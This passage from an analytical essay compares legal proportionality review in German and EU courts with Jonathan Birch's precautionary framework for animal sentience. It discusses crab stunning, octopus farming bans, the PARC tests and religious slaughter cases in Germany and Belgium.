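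A duty to take account of an estimate is weaker than a duty to follow it. The judges would not use the 6.7 gigatonnes as an exact limit, and they found no violation of Article 20a even though the Act left less than one gigatonne for all the years after 2030.

The complainants who lived in Germany won in part, but on different grounds. Because the Act allowed such high emissions before 2030, they might later face drastic restrictions on almost everything they did. The judges found this risk to their freedom disproportionate without clearer plans for the years after 2030, and gave lawmakers until the end of 2022 to provide them. The Act failed because it endangered the future liberty of people who were already alive and could sue, so the same argument is not available to crabs.

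### From the climate to animals

The 2021 order applied the duty of care to the climate, not to animals. Someone who wanted to extend the duty to crabs would have to show that the reasons for it also apply to crabs.

The reasoning about the binding force of Article 20a carries over well. The same article covers animals, and the judges twice cited an earlier ruling on animal protection to show that lawmakers may give the article more specific content and that its aims must compete with other constitutional interests. Neither citation concerned uncertain science. The judges also justified their review by noting that elections encourage short-term thinking and that future generations have no political voice. Animals have no vote either, but the harm to them happens now, so the point about short-term thinking applies less well to them.

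German law already protects some beings who hold no rights. Bodle and Sina (2021), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act*, note that only people alive now have a right to protection from climate change. The state still has a duty to protect future generations. A crab's lack of rights is therefore not by itself a reason to deny it precaution. But unlike crabs, future people will have rights once they are born, and nobody doubts that they will be able to suffer.

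The case for extending the duty to animals is weakest on the kind of uncertainty involved. The judges spoke of uncertain *causal relationships* of environmental relevance. Whether stunning shortens a crab's pain is a causal question but hardly an environmental one, and whether the crab can feel pain at all is a question about what kind of being it is. The climate scientists were unsure how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, but they did not doubt that floods and heat waves hurt people. An advocate could reply that the duty is meant to stop lawmakers from hiding behind scientific doubt, and that this danger is just as great with animals. That argument is reasonable, but a court would have to go beyond the wording of the order to accept it.

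Doubt about sentience could also come up earlier, when a court decides what the word "animals" covers. A crab is biologically an animal, but if judges read the clause as protecting only animals that can suffer, they would have to deal with that doubt before they could apply the duty of care.

**Serious or irreversible harm.** If crabs feel being boiled, the harm is serious, and the word "or" means that it need not also be irreversible. But the court's reasoning relied heavily on irreversibility. Carbon dioxide released today will restrict what people can do decades from now. A government that waits ten years to regulate kitchens can still stop the practice completely, although it can't help the crabs boiled in the meantime. A court could therefore accept that the harm is serious and still see less need to act before the evidence improves.

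**Sufficiently reliable indications.** An advocate would probably rely on the British review by Birch's team, which has less institutional backing than the IPCC's reports. More importantly, the IPCC could give a range for its estimate, but scientists who disagree about which brain structures sentience requires cannot average their theories. The court did not require numerical indications, so a careful review might still be enough for crabs. The standard would be much harder to meet for an animal that few scientists have studied.

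If a court accepted all of this, lawmakers could no longer dismiss the evidence about crabs because it falls short of proof. They would have to consider it, much as Birch's second principle requires policy-makers to consider precautions for sentience candidates. They could still decide against a stunning rule, just as the Climate Change Act survived review under Article 20a even though its carbon budget was almost used up.

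## Precaution in EU law and the proportionality it requires

The German climate ruling requires lawmakers to take account of reliable signs of serious harm even while the science is unsettled. It gives them less guidance on how far they may restrict the people who cause the risk. European Union law addresses both questions by allowing authorities to act before a risk is proved and requiring their measures to be proportionate.

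The EU treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with the environment and do not define it. Judges and the EU's executive, the European Commission, worked out most of the detail, largely in disputes about food and farming.

### Acting before there is proof

In 1996 the European Commission banned exports of British beef. Many British cattle had BSE, a fatal brain disease, and scientists suspected but had not proved that people could catch a form of it from beef. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban in May 1998. *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) quotes the central passage of the judgment. If the "existence or extent" of a risk to human health is uncertain, the EU's institutions may take protective measures without waiting until the reality and seriousness of the risk are fully apparent. They may therefore act even when it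 is uncertain whether there is any risk at all.

The next leading case concerned antibiotics that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. The Council, made up of member governments, banned several of these additives, including Pfizer's virginiamycin and Alpharma's bacitracin zinc, for fear that bacteria would become resistant and doctors would lose drugs they needed for people. Both companies sued. In 1999 a judge refused to suspend the ban while the cases were pending. According to a press release from the European Court of Justice, he reasoned that a rise in resistance in human medicine could not be ruled out and would be very serious. Pfizer argued that the Council had made errors in assessing the risk and had misapplied the precautionary principle, but the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, rejected all its claims in September 2002, according to UNEP, the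 UN's environment programme.

The 2002 judgment also limits precaution. Although the Council did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, a preventive measure may not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified. *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, quotes this passage.

Bayer later challenged the Commission's 2013 restrictions on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides suspected of harming bees. It lost in 2018 and again on appeal in 2021. The uncertainty was about how much the insecticides harmed colonies in ordinary farm use. Because the dispute was about the survival of colonies, it could be resolved without deciding whether bees can feel.

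### The Commission's five principles

The Commission's Communication of 2000 is guidance and does not change the treaties. In it, the Commission separates the decision whether to act from the choice of a measure. It calls the decision whether to act "eminently political", because a society has to decide how much risk it will accept. Officials may decide to do nothing, or only to fund research or warn the public.

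Precaution in EU law applies only after someone has identified a possible harmful effect and scientists have evaluated it as fully as they can without being able to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Officials should not then excuse inaction on the grounds that nobody has proved cause and effect or calculated a probability. They should also consider the views of a minority of scientists, provided those scientists are credible and reputable.

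If officials do act, the Commission expects the measure to satisfy five principles, the first of which is proportionality. The measure must be able to achieve the chosen level of protection, and officials should consider less restrictive alternatives that protect equally well. These demands resemble the suitability and necessity stages of the courts' test. The Commission also says that a measure must not aim at zero risk, and that a total ban can be excessive, though it is sometimes the only possible response.

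Whether a measure is proportionate depends heavily on the level of protection chosen, which is a political decision. If a government tolerates very little risk of pain to crabs, only a strict stunning rule will achieve its goal, but a leaflet might be enough if it tolerates more.

Part of the restraint comes from another principle, the examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. The Commission does something like balancing here, asking for an overall advantage, considering more than financial effects, and giving public health greater weight than economic considerations. Crabs cannot easily benefit from that priority, because the Communication covers animal health but does not mention animal suffering, which a healthy crab might experience when boiled.

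Non-discrimination means treating comparable situations alike, so a stunning rule could not arbitrarily apply only to imported lobsters. Consistency, a word Birch later used for one of his four tests, is more demanding. If the data are incomplete, a precaution should be comparable in nature and scope to measures in equivalent areas where the data are complete. For crabs, the obvious comparison is with the slaughter of animals whose sentience few people doubt, such as pigs, so stricter rules for crabs than for pigs would be hard to justify.

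The last principle, review, allows a measure to stay in force while the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high, but requires that research continue and that officials reconsider the measure as results come in. The Commission ties the timing of review to scientific progress and sets no deadline. That makes sense for an additive whose effects researchers can study, but if scientists never agree on what kind of brain sentience requires, a provisional stunning rule would in effect be permanent.

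The Commission also allows lawmakers to make producers supply the evidence, as they already must for medicines and pesticides. This works badly for sentience because a fishing fleet has no accepted way to show that crabs feel nothing, whereas a company can test whether a pesticide is safe.

### One indicator in one species

The EU recognises animals as sentient beings in the Lisbon Treaty and is committed to precaution, but it has no rules for applying precaution to animal sentience. Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, tried to supply some. He started from the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. He replaced environmental damage with serious harm to animal welfare, and uncertainty about causes with uncertainty about sentience.

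He then proposed a rule of evidence, which he called BAR, that applies to whole biological orders of animals. The 300 or so species of octopus form one order, and some 15,000 species of decapod form another. Under BAR, lawmakers should treat an order as sentient if sound experiments provide statistically significant evidence of at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species.

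A credible indicator shows that the animal's brain combines information about injury with other information and uses it to make flexible decisions. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel found an example in hermit crabs, which traded off the quality of their shells against the strength of the electric shocks they received inside them. Birch considered this enough to protect all decapods.

The rule is lenient about inferring sentience from one indicator and about extending that inference from one species to its whole order, but Birch did not want to relax the standards for the experiments themselves. *Refining the precautionary framework* (Birch 2017), his reply to commentators, applies this to *Stentor*, a single-celled organism. Biologists had described it avoiding irritating particles in increasingly drastic ways, and one thought that recently fed cells were slower to swim off, as if reluctant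 to leave their food. Birch treated these anecdotes as hypotheses that still needed testing. The *Pfizer* judges similarly required more than unverified conjecture.

The judges' threshold in *Pfizer* prevents authorities from acting when the evidence is too weak, whereas Birch's threshold, BAR, sets the point at which they *should* act. Once the evidence meets BAR, his second rule, ACT, brings the animals within the scope of protective legislation. Birch also wants lawmakers to stop asking at that point whether preventing the harm is worth it compared with their other goals, a step the Commission requires, and to look for the most cost-effective way to prevent it.

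Several commentators thought one indicator was too few. Mallatt (2017), in *Shoring up the precautionary BAR*, wanted a second, and the case of decapods shows why. In 2005 an expert panel of the EU's food safety authority recommended including decapods in the law on animal experiments, mainly because morphine seemed to dull crabs' defensive reactions. Elwood and a colleague later failed to find the effect in another species, and suggested that the drug might have just stopped the crabs from moving. By then the EU had dropped decapods from its 2010 directive after biomedical researchers objected. Birch drew the opposite lesson, pointing out that governments did not revisit the question even as new evidence from other experiments kept arriving.

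He nevertheless revised his rules. If an order has one indicator but not two, lawmakers may fund urgent research and review the matter soon, with a presumption in favour of protection if no new evidence appears. He also accepted the proposal in *A risk assessment and phylogenetic approach* (Brown 2017) to let evidence about two orders support conclusions about a third closely related to both. But he rejected Leadbeater's suggestion that the law should presume all animals sentient, because nobody has clear standards for evidence that an animal is *not* sentient.

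### Klein's objection

In *Precaution, proportionality and proper commitments* (2017), the philosopher Colin Klein finds Birch's extension of the precautionary principle plausible but asks how the law should incorporate proportionality. Following the philosopher Daniel Steel, he treats the principle as a *meta-norm*, a rule about how to make other rules. He expects laws derived from it to be cruder than one would like.

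He also thought the principle could have contradictory implications. Precaution counts against using decapods in research because they may be sentient, but also in favour of it because the research might help to cure cancer.

Birch answered that precautionary principles apply to particular risks, and that no single one covers every decision. His own principle would bring decapods within animal welfare law without banning research on them. He also adopted Steel's account of proportionality, under which the principle that justifies a precaution must not also prohibit it, and the precaution must reduce the threat effectively while minimizing side effects.

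This answers the charge of contradiction but leaves the question about proportionality open. Suppose decapods are covered and a regulator has to decide whether to allow a painful experiment that might help cancer patients. The regulator can use cost-effectiveness to choose the least burdensome way to spare the animals, much as a court does at the necessity stage, but not to decide whether sparing them is worth losing the experiment. Birch deliberately left the content of the rules open, so his framework doesn't answer that question.

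He avoided the comparison because arguments about how to measure a crab's suffering against human well-being could go on indefinitely while the animals remain unprotected. Yet he also wrote that protecting decapods is worth the likely burdens, such as higher food prices and more paperwork for scientists. That is already a balancing judgement, though he made it without numbers. Ng (2017), in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, would weigh benefits and burdens openly, with more caution where the benefits are large relative to the burdens.

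### From one indicator to five of eight

Birch's team used a more demanding checklist for the British government's 2021 review. The checklist has four criteria about the nervous system, such as pathways linking nociceptors to brain regions that integrate information, and four about behaviour, such as tending a wound or seeking out painkillers when injured. If researchers have high confidence that an order of animals meets at least five of the eight, the law should regard those animals as sentient.

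Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, defend this five-criterion threshold by comparing it with the United States' 1970 decision to extend its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, including birds. They calculate that birds then met only three of the eight criteria with high confidence. Two insect orders, one containing flies and mosquitoes and the other cockroaches and termites, now meet six. Anyone who thinks it was right to protect birds on weaker evidence has little reason to object that five criteria are too few.

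One could object that people had better reasons to believe in bird sentience from the start. Fischer and colleagues reply that in 1970 many psychologists were still behaviourists, and many people thought that consciousness required language or a neocortex, which birds lack. That is a fair reply, but people who approve of the decision today know how the evidence turned out, which may make the decision look better founded than it was. The precedent is also limited because the 1970 law excluded birds used in research and farming, where protection would have been most burdensome. It therefore supports acting on modest evidence when precaution imposes little burden, but gives less support for more burdensome measures.

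Fischer and colleagues point out that nobody who defends the checklist claims that meeting five criteria guarantees sentience, or that it raises the probability above a particular value such as 50%. Even rats without most of their brains, which are presumably not conscious, can protect an injury flexibly. The authors suggest several ways to reduce false alarms:

- **Negative evidence:** The checklist gives an order no points for a trait whether nobody has looked for it or researchers have looked and found it missing. The second result should count against sentience.
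- **Weights:** Seeking painkillers might deserve more points than simple learning, and a strong study more than a weak one.
- **Evolutionary relationships:** Nobody has tested fleas for nociceptors, but they are close relatives of flies, and every insect studied so far has at least some of the relevant genes. Other traits vary a great deal within an order, so evidence from one species may not apply to the rest.

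They expect such changes to affect which precautions are justified for insects, but probably not whether any are.

### Is possible sentience a hypothetical risk?

A restaurant fighting a stunning rule could argue that crab pain is the kind of risk that *Pfizer* excludes. If BSE or resistant bacteria harmed people, doctors would be able to diagnose the illness. Scientists lacked evidence that beef or feed additives caused it, but further research could provide that. Elwood and Appel verified that hermit crabs trade off keeping a good shell against avoiding shocks, but not that the shocks hurt, and repeating the experiment with more crabs would not verify that either. On this view, the step from behaviour to feeling remains a conjecture however good the experiments are.

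The government could reply that the judges excluded only *mere* conjecture, whereas an experiment tested for the trade-off. If the crabs had ignored the quality of the shell, the result would have counted against the trade-off. In other fields, regulators also rely on inferences they haven't directly verified. For example, the Commission lists using animal experiments to predict effects on people among the ordinary methods of cautious risk assessment. The government doesn't need to put a probability on crab sentience either. In a dispute about growth hormones, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body rejected the view that a risk assessment must be quantitative and must establish a minimum degree of risk.

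The comparison with animal experiments isn't perfect, because doctors can later check a prediction about people against real patients. The government still has the better argument, because the *Pfizer* rule concerns the evidence available when the authorities act and does not require that science will one day settle the matter. Several independent lines of experimental evidence probably make the risk to crabs more than hypothetical in the judges' sense. The risk to *Stentor* remains hypothetical, at least until someone runs the experiments.

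Getting past that rule would allow the EU to require stunning but would not oblige it to. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats precaution as an inner limit on the discretion of EU institutions, which could make it easier to challenge them for doing too little. But where the institutions have broad discretion, as they did in *Fedesa*, the case about hormones for farm animals, the judges intervene only against manifest errors. That standard protects a cautious legislature against a legal challenge from the restaurants, and it would equally protect one that looked at the evidence about crabs and chose to fund more research instead.

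## Birch's four tests beside the courts' four stages

In 2017 Birch gave lawmakers no way to judge whether protecting an animal is worth the burden it imposes. In *The Edge of Sentience*, he proposes four tests for whether a precaution is proportionate. He designed them for panels of ordinary citizens advised by experts, though he thinks even a chef setting rules for one kitchen could keep them in mind.

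Birch calls this a "pragmatic analysis". He proposes which questions people should discuss, and in which order, so that others can trust the result. He isn't trying to define the word "proportionate". The group sets aside any option that fails a test, and an option that passes all four counts as proportionate. The initials of the tests spell PARC.

### The PARC tests

Under the test of **permissibility-in-principle**, an option deserves further discussion only if it could, in the right circumstances, be part of an ethically permissible response, given the values people share. Part of this test is legal. A precaution that violates an absolute right, such as freedom from torture, slavery or medical experiments without consent, is disproportionate whatever it achieves. One that restricts a qualified right can still be considered. The rest is moral. Even if lawyers advised that the state may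 force people to be vaccinated in a pandemic, a panel might find this so unethical that it refuses to consider it further.

**Adequacy.** Birch defines an adequate response as one that reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if no response can do that, reduces it as far as any permissible option can. The fallback suits a pandemic in which governments take many measures and none makes the risk negligible. Birch sets no numerical threshold, because cases differ and people don't agree on the probabilities. Experts can estimate how far each option would reduce the risk, but deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement, like the one people make when they tolerate the dangers of driving.

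**Reasonable necessity** requires that a response impose no harms or costs beyond those reasonably necessary to achieve adequacy, and that it keep the remaining ones as small as possible. Birch is worried about people adding measures to a package that is already adequate. In 2018 the EU banned three neonicotinoids because of evidence linking them to the collapse of bee colonies. It could have banned the whole group, or all synthetic pesticides, but policy-makers thought either ban would be excessive for the threat they had identified. Birch doesn't say whether they were right.

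**Consistency** requires that people be able to reconcile the response with how they treat other risks. If crabs get less protection than fish, the reason should be evidence, not prejudice. Simultaneous measures should not work against each other, as they did in the summer of 2020, when the British government encouraged people to return to restaurants while preparing for a second wave of COVID-19. A precaution should not create a new threat serious enough to justify undoing it.

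### How the tests compare with the legal stages

| Birch's test | Nearest legal rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility-in-principle | Legitimate aim; absolute rights | Birch screens the measure, while courts screen its aim |
| Adequacy | Suitability; prohibition of insufficient protection | A slight contribution makes a measure suitable but may leave it inadequate |
| Reasonable necessity | Necessity | Birch compares adequate options, while German judges compare equally effective ones |
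| Consistency | The European Commission's principle of consistency | The courts' test has no such stage |
| No separate test | Balancing | Birch spreads the weighing over other tests |

A panel using the PARC tests doesn't need to examine the aim, because it meets to discuss a risk that experts have already identified. Courts also treat absolute rights separately from proportionality, so if officials torture someone, a judge doesn't ask whether the torture was proportionate. Birch makes the same prohibition part of proportionality.

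The difference between adequacy and suitability matters most for weak measures. A leaflet on humane killing passes the suitability stage because it helps a little. A panel using the PARC tests might discard it at the adequacy test, before considering the burdens stricter measures would impose.

Adequacy is therefore closer to the prohibition of insufficient protection, but more demanding. German judges step in only when protection falls significantly short, because they are reviewing a choice that belongs to lawmakers. Birch's panel advises on the choice itself, so it has no reason to hold back in this way.

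Reasonable necessity resembles the British version of the necessity stage more than the German one. Under Reed's test, a milder measure can count as an alternative even if it achieves slightly less. Suppose stunning a crab is slightly better for it than a quick cut with a knife, but both methods make the risk acceptable. A panel could let cooks use the knife because it is cheaper. A German judge would have to reject the knife as an alternative because it doesn't protect crabs equally well.

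### What Birch borrowed

The sources Birch names suggest that he did not adapt his four tests from the courts' four stages. He does, however, borrow from human-rights law in the test of permissibility. He cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, for the list of absolute rights, and he describes qualified rights in lawyers' usual terms.

Birch takes the consistency test's concern about precautions that create new threats from Daniel Steel. He also cites the European Commission, mainly to disagree with it. He takes the Commission to mean consistency with earlier policies, which he thinks would hold decisions back when the evidence is changing quickly. Under his version, people may break with precedent if they can justify it.

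Birch names no source for the definitions of adequacy and reasonable necessity. Steel is a more likely influence than the German rules against doing too little and too much, which the definitions resemble. In his 2017 reply to Klein, Birch had already adopted Steel's requirement that a precaution reduce the threat effectively while minimising side effects.

Nothing in the rest of the book suggests that Birch had the courts' stages in mind. When he relates his framework to other precautionary ideas, he discusses Steel but no court. His chapter on invertebrates cites Swiss, New Zealand and English rules on slaughter, but no legal doctrine of proportionality. He comes closest when he remarks that proportionality lies in the background of much UK animal welfare law.

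### Where balancing reappears

None of the PARC tests requires people to ask whether the reduction in risk justifies the burden. This matters in the example used earlier to illustrate the two constitutional limits. In its invented figures, a duty to stun crabs or kill them quickly brought crabs a gain of 8 and put a burden of 3 on cooks, while a ban on cooking crab brought a gain of 10 and a burden of 30.

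If a panel decides that a gain of 8 makes the risk acceptable, the duty is adequate and the ban goes beyond what is necessary. If it decides that only a gain of 10 is enough, the ban is the only adequate option, so its whole burden is necessary. A German court would probably still strike down the ban at the balancing stage, because the last 2 points of gain add another 27 to the burden on cooks.

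So the result depends on how the panel decides what is *acceptable*. If it ignores what people would lose if the risk were reduced further, it has little reason to accept any risk. Birch seems to see this, because he wants the panel to remember that people's way of life requires them to tolerate some risks. A panel that follows this advice will be balancing the remaining danger to crabs against the value of cooking them.

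The fallback in the definition of adequacy doesn't solve the problem, because it requires the best achievable reduction without mentioning cost. It will also rarely apply when people create the risk themselves. Unlike the spread of a virus, boiling crabs can be stopped by government order, which would remove the risk from boiling. An acceptable level of risk is therefore almost always achievable, unless a ban is impermissible in principle. Birch rejected Michael Banner's standard, that people should reduce harm as far as reasonably possible, because it is always possible to stop. The same difficulty arises here, limited only by the word "acceptable".

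The word *reasonable* also brings in balancing. Birch says that a democratic process would be unlikely to approve a ban on driving as "reasonably necessary", although cars kill large numbers of insects. Yet only a ban would stop cars from killing insects altogether. The ban is therefore not reasonably necessary only if people already accept some of these deaths, or if a burden can be unreasonable even when no less burdensome measure is adequate. In the first case, the panel has already balanced the interests at the adequacy test. In the second, it balances them at the test of reasonable necessity, and may then find that no option passes both tests. Birch allows for that outcome when he imagines people concluding that they can do nothing proportionate for dust mites.

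The weighing is easiest to see when a precaution creates risks of its own. Birch's example is closing schools to slow a virus. Even if a panel agreed that closures were permissible in principle, adequate and reasonably necessary, it would still have to weigh the harm they might do. Sarah Lewis and colleagues argued during the pandemic that closures put children at risk of lost learning, isolation, abuse, and lower incomes and shorter lives later on, and that the precautionary course was therefore to keep schools open. Each side could present its policy as a precaution against the harm the other policy would cause.

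Birch would first look for a response that is proportionate to both risks. If there is none, he says, people must make a value judgement about which risk is more severe and deserves priority. The British government changed its judgement between November 2020, when it kept schools open during the lockdown, and January 2021, when it closed them while the Alpha variant was spreading quickly.

A judge would make much the same comparison at the balancing stage, but for every measure that reached it. Under the consistency test, the panel makes the comparison only if the precaution does enough harm to count as a rival threat. An expensive stunner is a burden on a small restaurant but not a catastrophe, so the panel would have to weigh its cost under "acceptable" or "reasonable", or not at all.

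Birch leaves out a separate balancing test because he doesn't want the value judgements hidden in cost-benefit analyses to dictate a policy, though he accepts such analyses as evidence. A balancing test would not have to depend on them, since judges balance interests without a common unit and citizens could too. Birch's general definition of a proportionate step already refers to both the strength of the reasons for an activity and the severity and duration of the suffering, which are the two things a balancing test would weigh.

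Reed prefers a structured test because separate questions "make value judgments more explicit". By that standard, the PARC tests would be better with a fifth question about whether the gain justifies the burden. Without it, two people who disagree about how much a cook's income matters could appear to disagree about how much risk to crabs is acceptable. The omission also creates a legal danger, because Birch lets restrictions of qualified rights pass the permissibility test on the understanding that people will judge later whether they are proportionate. If nobody then weighs the burden openly, a measure could pass all four tests and still fail in court.

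### A ban on octopus farming

Birch thinks it would be proportionate to ban octopus farming. This case is harder to decide under either approach than crab-stunning. When he was writing, no country had a well-established octopus farming industry, but people were trying to start one in Spain, Japan, Mexico, Chile and China.

Birch recommends a licence instead of a ban for most new kinds of animal farming. A company would have to follow a code of good practice and let inspectors in. If no code existed for the species, independent experts would write one at the company's expense. He makes an exception for octopuses, which are solitary and usually attack each other when kept together. Their soft skin injures easily, and under stress they sometimes eat their own arms. Aquariums give each octopus its own tank with shelter and stimulation, which no farm could afford to do at scale. Octopuses also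 eat other sea animals, so farming them is not a sustainable source of protein, whereas insect farming might be.

A panel would readily find the ban on octopus farming permissible, since it restricts only a qualified freedom to do business. The ban is also adequate, because it removes the risk that farming creates. A loose licence would be inadequate because it would leave octopuses crowded together.

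It is hard to decide whether a strict licence would be enough. Birch says only that octopus farming is "very unlikely" to meet reasonable expectations. A company could argue that if he is right, no farm will ever meet a code that requires separate, enriched tanks, so the licence protects octopuses as well as a ban does. It could add that if he is wrong and someone invents a humane farm, the ban would stop a harmless business. The government could reply that inspectors miss things, that companies will press for weaker codes, and that a farm also needs a humane way to kill the animals. A panel that found the remaining risk acceptable would have to choose the licence, because the ban would then impose more than was reasonably necessary.

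A German court might well find that the ban passes the necessity stage, because a licence that left even slightly more suffering would not be an equally effective alternative. The company would have a better chance in a British court, which could ask whether the extra suffering would unacceptably compromise the ban's aim. But the company would still have to overcome the argument that lawmakers may adopt general rules that are hard on an unusual case, such as the one inventor with a humane farm.

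At the balancing stage, German judges would first have to decide what the ban restricts. If farming octopuses is one way of working as a fish farmer, the ban only has to meet the most lenient standard in the Pharmacy judgment. If it is an occupation of its own, the ban excludes people however skilled they are, so the strictest standard applies, and the dangers must be provable or highly probable. Under Birch's framework, a realistic possibility that octopuses are sentient is enough to start the discussion, and the panel may approve a ban without deciding that they are probably sentient.

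The age of the industry would also matter. A ban would cause little financial loss where nobody farms octopuses yet, but a company that had already built tanks would lose its investment. A court could consider that loss when balancing, and might require compensation, as the German court did for the publishers of expensive art books. Birch's panel could reach a similar result through reasonable necessity, which includes minimizing unavoidable costs.

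Under the consistency test, the panel would also have to consider other farmed animals. Birch argues that people who accept farming mammals and birds under welfare standards should demand equivalent standards for new species, and that octopus farms could not meet them. The company might point out that the law tolerates crowded chicken sheds. The panel could answer by recommending better conditions for chickens. A court hearing the company's challenge could not make that recommendation, and would probably treat the comparison with chickens as a separate complaint about unequal treatment.

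### The objection from London

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) argue that the practical effect of Birch's principles depends on standards of proportionality that are "undertheorized and left to committee". They also argue that the word "precaution" doesn't specify which mistake to avoid. Someone who most wants to spare fish will restrict fishing on weak evidence of pain, while someone who most wants to protect people's liberty will wait for strong evidence. They find this second kind of caution in John Stuart Mill, who in effect put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom.

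Courts start closer to Mill, because the state must justify a restriction once someone shows that it affects a right. Birch starts from the risk to the animal and considers the burden on people later. The reviewers accept that his insistence on reasonable and proportionate measures may protect liberty in practice, but they see no reason why caution about harm to sentience candidates should always take priority over caution about liberty.

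They also find it unclear how cautious Birch means to be. Paying 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is simply a good bet, because the expected loss is 10. Paying 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 is precautionary in a stricter sense, because the expected loss is only 5. The PARC tests would allow the second payment if people found the 1% risk unacceptable and had no cheaper way to reduce it enough. The tests do not require people to compare the 10 with the 5, which they often couldn't do without agreed probabilities of sentience.

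In their review, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of London, which, like any city, causes the deaths of huge numbers of insects and other animals every year. No ordinary panel would think it proportionate to raze the city to prevent this, but they ask why not, since the animals there outnumber the people by several orders of magnitude. They imagine a panel that gives each species seats according to its population, its chance of being sentient and its degree of sentience. If each of the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects has a 10% chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience, together they would count as much as 10¹² people. With about 8 billion humans alive, insects would get around a hundred seats for every human one.

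Birch's text contains several answers. A panel could reject destroying millions of people's homes as impermissible in principle. His principles also concern suffering, not death as such. Insects die in fields and marshes too, and nobody knows whether they would suffer less if these replaced the city, so there is no good evidence that razing London would reduce the risk. The people driven out would also suffer and have to live somewhere else, which creates rival risks under the consistency test.

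These answers work partly because razing a city is so destructive, and they are less useful for pesticides. Birch cites an estimate that about 100 trillion insects live on insecticide-treated land in the United States at any one time, and notes that the chemicals often kill slowly. Farmers would lose a great deal under a ban, but it would be far less destructive than razing a city. Birch thinks a democratic process would probably not approve such a ban as reasonably necessary. He is probably right, but he is predicting how people would decide, and the reviewers are asking why they should decide that way.

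One possible reason is that humans have more sophisticated minds, so their interests count for more. The reviewers reply that future AI systems with still more sophisticated minds could then take priority over humans. Birch (2026) argues in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* that granting robust rights to individual insects is untenable. That answers arguments from insects' rights, but the argument about London requires only that each insect has a very small weight and that there are very many insects.

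Birch's remaining defence is that he deliberately leaves conflicts between values to a panel of citizens, because he does not believe that anyone is an expert on the relative importance of those values. If an informed panel put no limit on torturing octopuses, he says, he would have to accept the force of its verdict for public policy, though not in his private life. He doubts that any panel would do this. John Adenitire, a legal scholar, worries that the search for consensus will still leave animals with minimal protection, and sees rights as a more robust standard.

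Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect panels to favour tradition and human interests, which is hard to reconcile with a principle of erring on the side of the animals. They imagine a philosopher called "Birch+" who keeps Birch's principles, concludes that panels of humans would violate them, and gives human interests much less priority. One reviewer is tempted by that conclusion, while the other would rather change the principles that lead to it.

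## Courts weighing animal protection against fundamental rights

Birch leaves it to panels of citizens to decide how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's loss. Judges have already had to decide this in disputes about butchers, egg producers, brain researchers and goose farmers. In most of these disputes, someone claimed a fundamental right, and the animals' welfare was considered only as the state's reason for restricting that right. In others, a government had sided with producers, and opponents asked a court to require stronger protection for the animals.

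### A Muslim butcher in Hesse

A Turkish citizen and devout Sunni Muslim ran a butcher's shop in Hesse that he had taken over from his father. German law requires butchers to stun warm-blooded animals before bleeding them, but authorities can exempt a butcher whose customers belong to a religious group with mandatory rules against stunning. The shop owner received such exemptions until September 1995. Earlier that year, the Federal Administrative Court had ruled against another applicant, accepting a lower court's finding that Islam had no such mandatory rule. The court added that believers could eat fish, vegetables or imported meat. After that ruling, the authorities refused to give the shop owner another exemption.

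He won in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgement of the First Senate of 15th January, 2002* (2002). Only Germans can rely on the Basic Law's guarantee of occupational freedom, so the judges reviewed his case under the general right to personal freedom. They gave that right extra weight because slaughtering in this way also expressed his faith.

The stunning requirement easily passed the early stages of proportionality review. Protecting animals for ethical reasons is a legitimate aim. Some researchers doubted that stunning spares sheep and calves much pain, and the judges accepted that there was "no final scientific answer". But a European convention and an EU directive were both based on the assumption that stunning does, and the judges found it at least justifiable for parliament to assume the same.

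The judges decided the case by weighing the butcher's interests against animal protection. Without an exemption, a devout Muslim could not work as a butcher in Germany. He could sell imported meat, but neither he nor his customers could be sure that it met the rules of their faith. The judges also acknowledged that animals feel pain and that the public cares a great deal about protecting them. Yet the Animal Protection Act forbids only suffering inflicted "without reasonable cause", and it lets people kill animals without stunning them in emergencies, while hunting and when controlling pests. The judges reasoned that if parliament could make exceptions for practical reasons and for tradition, it could not rule one out for religion.

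They therefore kept the statute but interpreted it differently. A butcher now has to explain convincingly that his group's shared beliefs require meat from animals slaughtered without stunning, and the state may not judge whether those beliefs are correct. Authorities can still check his skill and attach conditions to spare the animals avoidable pain.

Later in 2002, Parliament gave animal protection constitutional rank by adding animals to Article 20a of the Basic Law. In 2006, however, the Federal Administrative Court held that this had left the legal position essentially unchanged. According to the Bundestag's research service, the judges thought it was up to lawmakers to strike a new balance. *Staatsziel Tierschutz* (Maisack, 2018) quotes a constitutional commentary that helps to explain the ruling. According to the commentary, when constitutional values conflict, judges should consider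 how strongly the particular rule affects each of them. Article 20a gave animal protection a firmer legal basis, but the burden on the butcher was as heavy as before.

### The Belgian stunning decrees

Belgium also used to exempt religious slaughter from its stunning rules. After the country's regions took over responsibility for animal welfare in 2014, Flanders and Wallonia abolished the exemption. Since 2019, religious slaughter there has required reversible stunning, which makes the animal unconscious without killing it, so that it still dies from loss of blood. The method did not yet work well enough on cattle, so Flanders let slaughterers stun cattle immediately after cutting their throats.

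Nobody in either parliament voted against the decrees. But Belgium's Council of State, which advises on draft laws, had warned in 2006 and again in 2017 that abolishing the exemption would restrict religious freedom disproportionately.

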